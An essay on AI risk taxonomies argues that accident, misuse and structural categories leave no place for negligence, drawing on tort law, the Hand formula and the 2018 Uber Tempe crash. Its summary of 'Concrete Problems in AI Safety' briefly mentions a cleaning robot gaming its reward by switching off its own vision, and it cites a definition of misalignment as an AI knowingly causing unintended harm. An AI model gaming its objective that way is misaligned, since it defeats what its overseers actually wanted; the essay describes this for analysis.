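# Negligence as a Missing Category in AI Catastrophe Taxonomies

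## How AI risk came to be divided into accident, misuse and structure

Researchers, companies and governments commonly sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into three groups. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as a fraudster who deceives a victim with a fabricated video. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions, and that no one actor could prevent by changing its own behaviour. One example is an arms race that no single country can end by holding back.

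Versions of this three-part division appear in official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform policymakers, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The categories matter in practice because people tend to propose a different remedy for each: better engineering for accidents, limits on access for misuse, and regulation or international agreement for structural problems.

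Critics of dividing AI risk into accident, misuse and structure say the division has no proper place for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, whether or not the actor noticed the risk. Their criticism is easier to follow knowing that the three categories were introduced one at a time, by people with different purposes.

### Accidents and misuse

The best-known version of the accident category comes from a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to give machine learning researchers safety problems that were ready for experiments. Until then, public discussion of accidents had mostly concerned superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. The team thought such extreme scenarios led to speculation without much precision.

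"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers "specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors. (An objective function formally states what a system should maximise.) The paper also defined an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had some task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

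The team then sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. In other cases the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot check its behaviour often enough. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. In the third kind of accident, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies, or apply habits it learned in the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

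All of these describe mechanisms. The word "careful" appears in the definition, but the sorting doesn't depend on how careful the designer was. A broken vase would go under the same heading whether the team had tested its robot for a year or never tested it. Amodei and colleagues considered leaving side effects to each designer as a matter of individual responsibility, but preferred to treat them as a general technical problem, because side effects look alike across very different tasks and a solution to one might carry over to others. This was a sensible choice for a research agenda. The scheme has lasted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats it as a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of its problems with real-world cases to find out what such frameworks miss.

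"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave misuse one line, under the name "abuse", in a list of related topics that included privacy and fairness. A footnote distinguished abuse, such as a criminal training a hacking system to break into a website, from security problems, such as a criminal fooling somebody else's legitimate face recognition system.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which had Amodei among its 26 authors, gave misuse a full treatment. It covered only cases in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. One example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. Tailoring takes human labour, which limits how many people an attacker can target, and AI could remove that limit. The report left unintended harm to the field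 of AI safety, citing the 2016 paper as part of that field, and so intent came to separate the literature on misuse from the literature on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues explicitly set aside some threats that were neither accidents nor misuse. They named mass unemployment, conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster, and a "race to the bottom" in which competing groups neglect safety to get ahead. The last two come from interaction between actors who mean no harm. Brundage and colleagues called such threats real, important and urgent, but left them for further study.

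### The last step in a causal chain

One of those 26 authors, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, took up the excluded threats a year later with Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article for the national security outlet Lawfare, they observed that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach, which they thought was useful but incomplete.

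They argue that an analyst who calls a harm "misuse" looks at the person who misused the technology, while one who calls it an "accident" looks at the system that behaved in an unintended way. Both are looking at the last step in the chain of events that led to the harm. Policy then targets the same step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culpable individuals. Often, though, the chain is much longer, and a government could have intervened at many earlier points.

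Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories by asking what would have had to change to make the harm less likely. For misuse, the analyst imagines changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and for accidents, the analyst imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that a change in one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective instead assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did.

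They compare this to an avalanche. A particular skier or noise may set it off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep. If many people cross the slope, stopping one achieves little, because another will soon come along.

The historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the armies' train schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. A state that was acting defensively and unsure what its neighbours would do had little room to wait or to mobilise in part, and this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. In this account, nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as designed. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The example therefore supports the claim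 that a technology can contribute to a disaster without malfunction or abuse, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

Structural influence can run in two directions. In the first, AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI, combined with other new technology, allowed one state to track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the second state would have reason to fear for its forces. In a crisis, it would feel pressure to escalate first, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of such a war even if no AI systems were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim that this scenario was plausible. They also listed more ordinary cases, including monopolies (if AI favours large companies), the displacement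 of workers, and the erosion of privacy as personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

In the second direction, existing pressures shape how people build and use AI. The article's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers under pressure to impress had switched off an emergency braking system before the crash. Another example is military competition. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. Legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve such pressures within a country through regulation and liability rules that bind every competitor, but no authority has the standing to do this between countries.

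The second direction makes the groups harder to separate. When commercial pressure leads to a car crash, the car has still done something its makers did not want, so the crash is an accident that also has structural causes.

### From a way of looking to a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a "structural perspective" should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. Within a few years, people were discussing "structural risk" as though it were a separate kind of risk and asking how large it was. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to correct this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argued that structure is primarily a lens that an analyst can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse, by asking how incentives make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that end in harm.

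If that is right, it makes no sense to ask common questions such as what share of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural, because every part of it has some structural aspect. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

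Clarke and Whittlestone did not abandon the category of structural risk. Researchers who gain reputation by publishing language models may put those models into the hands of people who spread misinformation, and that case is both structural and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone also described scenarios in which competent people with no bad intent gradually hand control to increasingly advanced AI systems because they see no other way to stay competitive. They wrote that these scenarios are neither accidents nor misuse. They allowed that a writer could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided the writer said so and accepted vague boundaries. In a later exchange with a reader, one of the two was more sceptical and argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that sorting them by whichever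 cause is "mostly" responsible adds confusion.

Kilian (2024) builds on the idea of structural risk in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treating it as a distinct category and dividing it into three kinds, according to whether the causal chain starts with social structures, starts with an AI system, or runs in a harmful feedback loop between them. Kilian grants that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and describes sorting them as something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

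AI companies wanted categories for a more practical reason, which was to decide what to work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe, by then at the company, was a co-author. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing something its developer did not intend. The plan uses the word only for harm the system causes knowingly, and puts the rest of what others call accidents under mistakes. Each area groups harms that call for similar countermeasures. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas can overlap and do not cover every risk, but still use them to divide up the work. The plan covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them, and structural risks because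 they consider these much harder for a developer to address, since they often require new norms or institutions.

The wording had also changed. An overview in the same plan describes structural risks as harms from dynamics in which "no single agent is at fault". In the 2019 article, the test was whether changing one agent's behaviour would have lowered the risk, which is different from whether that agent was at fault. An engineer who gives in to commercial pressure may deserve blame even if a replacement would have given in too.

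OpenAI uses a shorter list. *Planning for AGI and beyond* names misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption, and *How we think about safety and alignment* names human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Societal disruption covers the effects of rapid change on society, such as rising inequality or shifts in social norms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI, and discusses the labour market and human autonomy under that heading. It notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management, but places this among the obstacles to managing risk, outside its three categories of risk. OpenAI's list and the report's thus keep one direction of structural influence, the effect of AI on society, and largely drop the other, the effect of competitive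 pressure on developers' conduct.

### What falls between the groups

One reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed borrowing a finer scale from the law. It runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident, which means something the person could not have been expected to know about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents more broadly, as any unintended harmful behaviour that comes from a design error. This includes errors that a more careful designer would have avoided. David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) set off a debate over whether negligent disasters should count as accidents.

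In the disputed case, a company releases an AI system without running a test that a careful developer would have run, and the system causes serious harm of the kind the test would have revealed. Nobody at the company wanted the harm, so it is not misuse in the usual sense. The system behaved in an unintended way, so most analysts would call the event an accident, but they would use the same label if the developer had run every reasonable test and been unlucky. The company may have felt pressure from its competitors, but it had the time and money for the test and was free to delay the release. Its managers either overlooked the risk or thought it too small to bother with.

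## What negligence means in law and how carelessness is judged

The law treats the managers who skipped the test differently depending on whether they overlooked the risk or noticed it and went ahead. Legal systems descended from English law, such as those of the United States, Canada and Australia, grade fault by what a person wanted, knew or should have known. Someone who meant to do harm may go to prison, but someone who was careless usually only owes the victim compensation.

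### From intent to accident

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes from the American Law Institute (an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics), sets out four grades of fault. Accident, where nobody is at fault, ranks below them. An imaginary crash in which a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian in falling snow and kills her can illustrate all five.

An engineer who altered the software so that the car would hit this pedestrian would have acted with intent, because her death was the engineer's conscious object. A different case is a manager who ordered a fleet of cars back to the depot through crowded streets in a snowstorm, after tests had shown the cars could not detect people in snow at all. The manager wanted the cars back and hoped nobody would be hurt, but knew an injury was practically certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and the Code calls it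 acting knowingly.

Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a company that puts its cars on snowy roads after validating their vision system only on sunny-weather data and seeing high error rates in simulated winter conditions. Harm is not certain, but the company knows about the risk. The company would be negligent if it sold its cars in a city that gets snow every winter and nobody thought to test them in snow. A crash would be a blameless accident if the company had tested its cars thoroughly in snow and fixed every fault it found, and the crash was caused by a defect that no reasonable test would have revealed.

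The pedestrian dies in all five cases. To establish intent, oblique intent or recklessness, a court needs evidence of what somebody wanted or knew. For negligence, it has to decide what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. A company can therefore be negligent even if nobody there thought about snow.

However, a company can stay unaware of a risk by choosing not to look. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. American courts apply a related doctrine, wilful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid confirming what they strongly suspect. In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist working on a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect and proposes a quick, reliable check. Her manager fears the drug won't be approved and tells her to keep to the agreed analysis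 plan. If nobody had noticed the signs, failing to run the check might have been negligent, but it would not have been wilful blindness.

Ordinary carelessness is seldom a crime under the Code. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a grade of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness. Even where negligence is enough for a conviction, the failure to notice the risk must be a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. An ordinary lapse is enough in a claim for compensation.

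Gross negligence falls between ordinary negligence and recklessness. It usually means an extreme departure from reasonable care, but legal systems define it differently. In some, it also depends on whether the person was aware of the danger, which makes it hard to tell apart from recklessness. If awareness isn't required, a car company that never tested its brakes could be grossly negligent even though its managers believed the brakes worked. The managers would not be reckless, because they did not know they were taking a risk.

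### What a claimant has to prove

Most negligence cases are claims in tort, the branch of law that lets an injured person seek compensation from whoever wronged them. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. According to Atkinson and Morrison's *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, that it breached the duty by acting unreasonably, that the breach caused the harm, and that the claimant was injured. The claimant must show that each of these is more probable than not, a much lower bar than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

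People generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but the duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's carelessness and defrauds a consumer. Under present negligence law, the consumer would probably have no claim, however careless the developer was, because the developer owed no duty to protect strangers from that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend the duty to cover such cases.

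Breach means falling below the standard of care, and the standard is objective. "Theories of the Common Law of Torts," in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, recounts the leading case, in which a farmer kept a hayrick near his neighbours' cottages. Someone warned him that the hay might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the hay caught fire and the fire spread to the cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better. On the same reasoning, a small AI company cannot excuse a dangerous product by saying that its staff worked as carefully as they knew how.

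What a reasonable person would do depends on what they could foresee. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, discusses the definition of negligence in a draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute. The three main factors in the definition are the foreseeable likelihood and foreseeable severity of harm, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk. Foreseeability is judged as of the time the defendant acted, though people who know the outcome may find it hard to judge that fairly. A defendant who did not foresee the danger can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. According to the draft's comments, reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. This is directly relevant to AI testing because a developer often learns what a system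 can do only by testing it.

Causation can be complicated. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, concerned a barge called the *Anna C*. In January 1944, two men from a tug badly adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor, and six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

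The court found that the attendant's absence had not caused the collision, because the two men would have ignored him if he had protested about the lines. But if he had been aboard, he would have discovered the leak and called for help, and the tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The *Anna C*'s owner could therefore recover full damages for the collision but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. An AI developer that skipped a test might similarly argue that the test would not have revealed the fault.

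Liability is also limited to harm that results from the risk that made the conduct careless. In Zipursky's example, a father gives his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent because the child might fire it, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the claim fails. If a company releases a chatbot without checking its medical advice, and the app overheats a user's phone and burns the user's hand, the missing medical check would not make the company liable for the burn.

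Successful claimants normally receive damages meant to return them to the position they were in before the injury. If the defendant acted maliciously, recklessly or fraudulently, a US court may add punitive damages, so the difference between negligence and recklessness can matter in a tort claim as well as in a criminal trial.

### Industry custom and the standard for experts

A developer accused of skipping a test may reply that no other company runs it either. This is relevant, because common practice in a trade is usually a fair guide to what is reasonable. But it isn't a complete defence, as Judge Learned Hand explained in a case about tugboats.

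Courts decide what care requires, even when a whole industry does less. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The government weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the captains missed a forecast of strong winds because the tugs had only the captains' private radio sets, which were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing an earlier, milder forecast. The tugs' owner pointed out that only one tug line supplied radios. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable, and the only way to learn of such dangers in time.

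The principle went further than the case needed. Hand added that tugs had no settled custom about radios, because some had them and some did not. He wrote that where some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. This narrower reasoning may matter more for AI developers. If one developer regularly runs an inexpensive safety test and publishes the method, its competitors will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected them to run it.

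Custom can still settle a case. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand, writing for the court, left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night and said that custom should perhaps decide the question.

The standard is higher for experts. A court compares a surgeon with a reasonably competent surgeon, not with a careful layperson. Ramakrishnan notes that the legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have proposed a professional standard for AI developers modelled on medical malpractice law. Such a standard would demand more skill of developers, but it might also give more weight to their customs, since courts have often let accepted medical practice define reasonable care. Deferring to custom works better when a profession has long experience of what causes harm, and frontier AI developers have had only a few years to gain it.

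### The Hand formula

If custom doesn't settle what care is reasonable, a court needs another test, and Hand's opinion in *Carroll Towing* offered one. A barge owner's duty to guard against the barge breaking loose depended on the probability that it would (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, the owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if B < PL.

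Hand discussed the factors in words, and the Second Circuit never put numbers on them. Barges were constantly moving in and out of a crowded wartime harbour, and the January days were short, but an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided only that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. This attendant had invented a story to explain his absence, which the court took as evidence that he had no excuse.

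*Efficiency Fairness and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out that P should be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, since most precautions only reduce a risk. Read literally, the formula compares the cost of the precaution with the whole expected harm.

The economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a model from which this version follows. Let x be the amount a company spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident that causes a loss L. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total expected cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

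x + p(x)L

Shavell takes the right level of care to be the one that makes this total as small as possible. At that level, the derivative of the total is zero:

1 + p′(x)L = 0, or −p′(x)L = 1

In words, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that spends less could prevent more than a dollar of expected harm with its next dollar.

The argument in a trial is usually about one particular precaution. If that precaution costs B and would have lowered the probability of an accident by Δp, and the accident causes a loss of L, then taking it would have changed the total of precaution costs and expected losses by B − ΔpL. On this account, leaving it out was negligent if B < ΔpL, because taking it would have lowered the total. This is the marginal form of Hand's inequality, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

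Suppose an AI company is about to release a system that could cause a $1 billion loss. Without testing, the probability of that loss is 1%. Basic testing costs $4 million and lowers the probability to 0.4%. A further round costs another $16 million and lowers it to 0.3%.

| Spending on testing | Probability of the loss | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | $10 million | $10 million |
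| $4 million | 0.4% | $4 million | $8 million |
| $20 million | 0.3% | $3 million | $23 million |

Omitting the basic testing is negligent because it costs $4 million and prevents $6 million in expected harm, but omitting the further round is not, because it costs $16 million and prevents only $1 million. The claimant needs to identify only one worthwhile precaution that the company left out, such as the basic testing, so the two rounds should be considered separately. Otherwise, a company that had done no testing might argue that testing was not worthwhile, because the whole programme costs $20 million and prevents only $7 million in expected harm.

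The marginal form also prevents false findings of negligence. Suppose the further round of testing cost only $3 million. The expected harm remaining after basic testing is $4 million, so a literal reading of B < PL would make it negligent to stop there. But the further round would prevent only $1 million of that harm, which is less than it would cost.

A company can be careless under this test even if the claimant can't prove that its carelessness caused the loss. Basic testing would have prevented six in ten of the disasters that happen without it, so on these figures alone, it is more probable than not that the missing tests caused the loss. A cheaper test that cost $1 million and lowered the probability from 1.0% to 0.7% would also be worth running, since it would reduce the expected loss by $3 million. But it would have prevented only three in ten disasters, so a claimant relying on those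 figures alone could prove carelessness but would lose for failing to prove causation.

Shavell also uses the model to show why liability for negligence should make companies careful. If the court sets the required care at $4 million, a company that spends this much owes no damages if there is a disaster. If it spends nothing, it will pay $10 million in damages on average. Spending $20 million gives no further protection from liability, so a company that wants to minimise its own costs spends $4 million.

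This result depends on the court being able to work out the best level of care and observe what the company actually did. Under strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), the court only needs to measure the harm. The negligence standard leaves out anything the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. At an AI company, it might be how seriously senior staff read the test results. Estimating L is a separate problem, and a much harder one if the possible harm is human extinction.

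### Reasonable care as a right

Many legal theorists think the formula misrepresents negligence. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* contrasts two accounts. In the economic account, which the judge and scholar Richard Posner did most to develop, tort law gives people an incentive to take worthwhile precautions, and the victim receives the money mainly as a reward for suing. Ernest Weinrib and others object that this leaves out the wrong done to the victim. It gives separate reasons for making the defendant pay and for paying the victim, but doesn't explain why this defendant owes this victim anything. In their view, people have a right that others take care around their bodies and property, and the defendant owes compensation for violating that right.

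Each side can explain why the farmer should pay for the damage his hayrick caused. Economists can argue that making him pay encourages other people to take efficient precautions, even if he could not have done better himself. On Weinrib's view, the farmer's limited abilities were a fact about him alone and could not reduce the care he owed his neighbours.

Whether courts actually use the Hand formula is also disputed. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003), argues that courts seldom mention the formula and that it almost never explains their decisions. Instead, he argues, they apply standards of justice that take account of the parties' rights and relationships. Even Hand mentioned the formula in only eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge, and according to Wright's article he never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. *Carroll Towing*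 is consistent with this, since the court settled on what it called a "fair requirement" without calculating anything. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* notes that Hand warned in 1949 that the quantities were hard to estimate, but it also reports a suggestion that insurers have the best information for doing so.

Some defenders of the Hand formula do not claim that courts do arithmetic. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) replies to Zipursky, who wanted to remove the formula from negligence law. The paper defends the formula because it separates reasonable care from customary practice and connects reasonable care to whether conduct was justified. The Restatement's three factors are also Hand's factors expressed in words, so a court can weigh likelihood, severity and burden without assigning them numbers.

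In the example, the two accounts are most likely to differ over the $16 million round of testing. If the company declines it, the company saves $16 million and other people face $1 million more in expected harm. Under the formula, the two sums are interchangeable. Someone who believes that those people have a right to reasonable care may doubt that the saving justifies the added risk, though they would still need to say how much care is enough. The basic testing is much less controversial, because on either account a company is careless if it exposes strangers to a serious danger that it could have more than halved at modest cost.

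### Measuring a company's fault

To apply any of these standards to a company, a court must decide whose knowledge counts. An engineer may know about a defect that no manager has heard of. Some courts look at what the person who directs the company knew, while others combine what different employees knew. Perrier instead proposes a formal measure, arguing that a company's knowledge now depends partly on its databases and AI systems.

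Perrier gives each procedure for finding out a fact a score between 0 and 1. The score is the product of speed, which falls as the procedure takes longer relative to a reference time, and reliability, which is one minus the error rate. With a reference time of 30 days, a check that takes one day and has a 5% error rate scores about 0.92. If the same check took 90 days, it would score about 0.24. A court could treat a company as able to have known a fact if the best procedure available to the company scores above a threshold.

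Perrier defines the grades of fault in these terms. A company is reckless if it relies on a system after its own validation records show the system is dangerously unreliable. It is negligent if it fails to maintain the ability to find out facts that matter legally. Perrier measures this ability as the share of such facts, weighted by importance, that the company could establish well enough. Perrier's example of negligence is a company that trains a medical diagnosis system mainly on data from one demographic group and never builds the standard tests of how well it works for other groups.

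The proposal is at an early stage. Perrier tested it on two invented companies, using 62 synthetic documents and four questions, and designed the simulation to produce clear differences between them. The simulation shows how to calculate the scores, but not whether they would match a judge's decisions. Someone would also have to choose the thresholds and decide which facts matter most, which means answering much of the old question of what care is reasonable.

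The line between recklessness and negligence also remains unclear. Perrier suggests that deploying a high-stakes AI system without validation could be evidence of recklessness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the deployment would be reckless only if somebody was aware of the danger and disregarded it. If no one at the company had thought of testing, the company would be negligent rather than reckless, however serious the omission.

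## The 2018 Uber crash under each category

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash and the company's earlier decisions, so the case is useful for comparing the three usual categories of AI risk with negligence.

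### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
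| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
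| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it disregarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the car held off braking while it checked the hazard, and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². After the delay, the software would brake up to that limit only if this would prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39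 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with small variations in Herzberg's movement. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 simulations and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, tested the same model on a closed course with a crash dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

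The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars.

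### Findings and penalties

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

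Arizona did not require companies testing with an operator in the car to apply for permission or submit a safety plan, while California already required a permit. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's oversight committee met only twice, and one member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' rules stifled innovation without adding much safety. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them.

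Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. ABC15 added that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

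These outcomes do not show that Uber took reasonable care. The prosecutor considered only criminal liability, which usually requires something worse than ordinary carelessness, and no court ruled on the family's claim because it was settled.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The crash counts as an accident in the sense used in AI safety, because Uber did not intend its car to hit anyone. Under this category, the important facts are the faults in the software, and the remedy is to fix them. Uber revised the software so that it kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

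However, these repairs dealt with a few faults in a system that likely had others. The NTSB pointed out that failures are normal in an experimental system, so the risk of testing it on public roads depends on the other safeguards. A list of software faults would not include the staffing decision to cut the number of operators from two to one.

Misuse in its usual sense doesn't apply because nobody used the car as a weapon. The broader definition, using AI unethically, could cover Vasquez, who was watching television while responsible for an experimental car. On this view, the remedies would be to punish careless operators and supervise the rest more closely. Uber later installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds.

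Focusing on Vasquez hides how likely such behaviour was. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB cited research showing that they get worse as the failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so replacing her would probably not have removed the risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked instead at the pressures on Uber's engineers, including competition from other companies and fear that a new chief executive would cut their unit. This perspective also includes Arizona's light regulation, and its remedy is to change the rules for everyone. The NTSB recommended that the federal government require and evaluate safety assessments, and that Arizona approve a company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

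Uber could have kept a second operator in each car despite the competition, though. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019), and Uber had done the same until about five months before the crash. The crash therefore had structural causes but was not a purely structural risk.

### The dispute over the brakes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the disabled brake to the engineers' fear that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. Clarke and Whittlestone repeated this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* and added that the crash could also be described as an accident, because the engineers had shown some incompetence. (They mistakenly wrote that a passenger had died.)

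A reader objected to calling the crash simply an accident. The reader argued that the engineers must have realised the change would probably make the car less safe, and so had decided to put looking good before safety, perhaps telling themselves that their jobs left them no choice. One of the two writers largely agreed, and said it would be better to say that the crash "can partly be described as an accident".

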